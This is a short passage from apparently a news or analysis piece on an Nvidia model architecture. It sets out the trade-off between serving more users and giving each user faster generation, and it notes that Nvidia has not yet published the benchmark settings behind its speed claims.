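Faisal also reports that the architecture was meant to keep agents fast as their context grows and to serve more users on each processor. These aims can conflict. If a processor served 20 users at 50 tokens per second each, five times the throughput could mean 100 users at the same speed or 20 users at 250 tokens per second each. Serving more users would lower the cost of running agents, but only the higher speed would make each agent finish sooner.

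Nvidia's advertised speed leads for Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra shrank or disappeared with other number formats and text lengths. To judge the new claim, a customer would therefore need to know the comparison model, the number formats, the processors and the lengths of the inputs and answers. Nvidia has not yet published a technical report with these settings or the new model's size and layer arrangement. It also has not explained how much of the finished model will come from the base model it is developing with Mistral.
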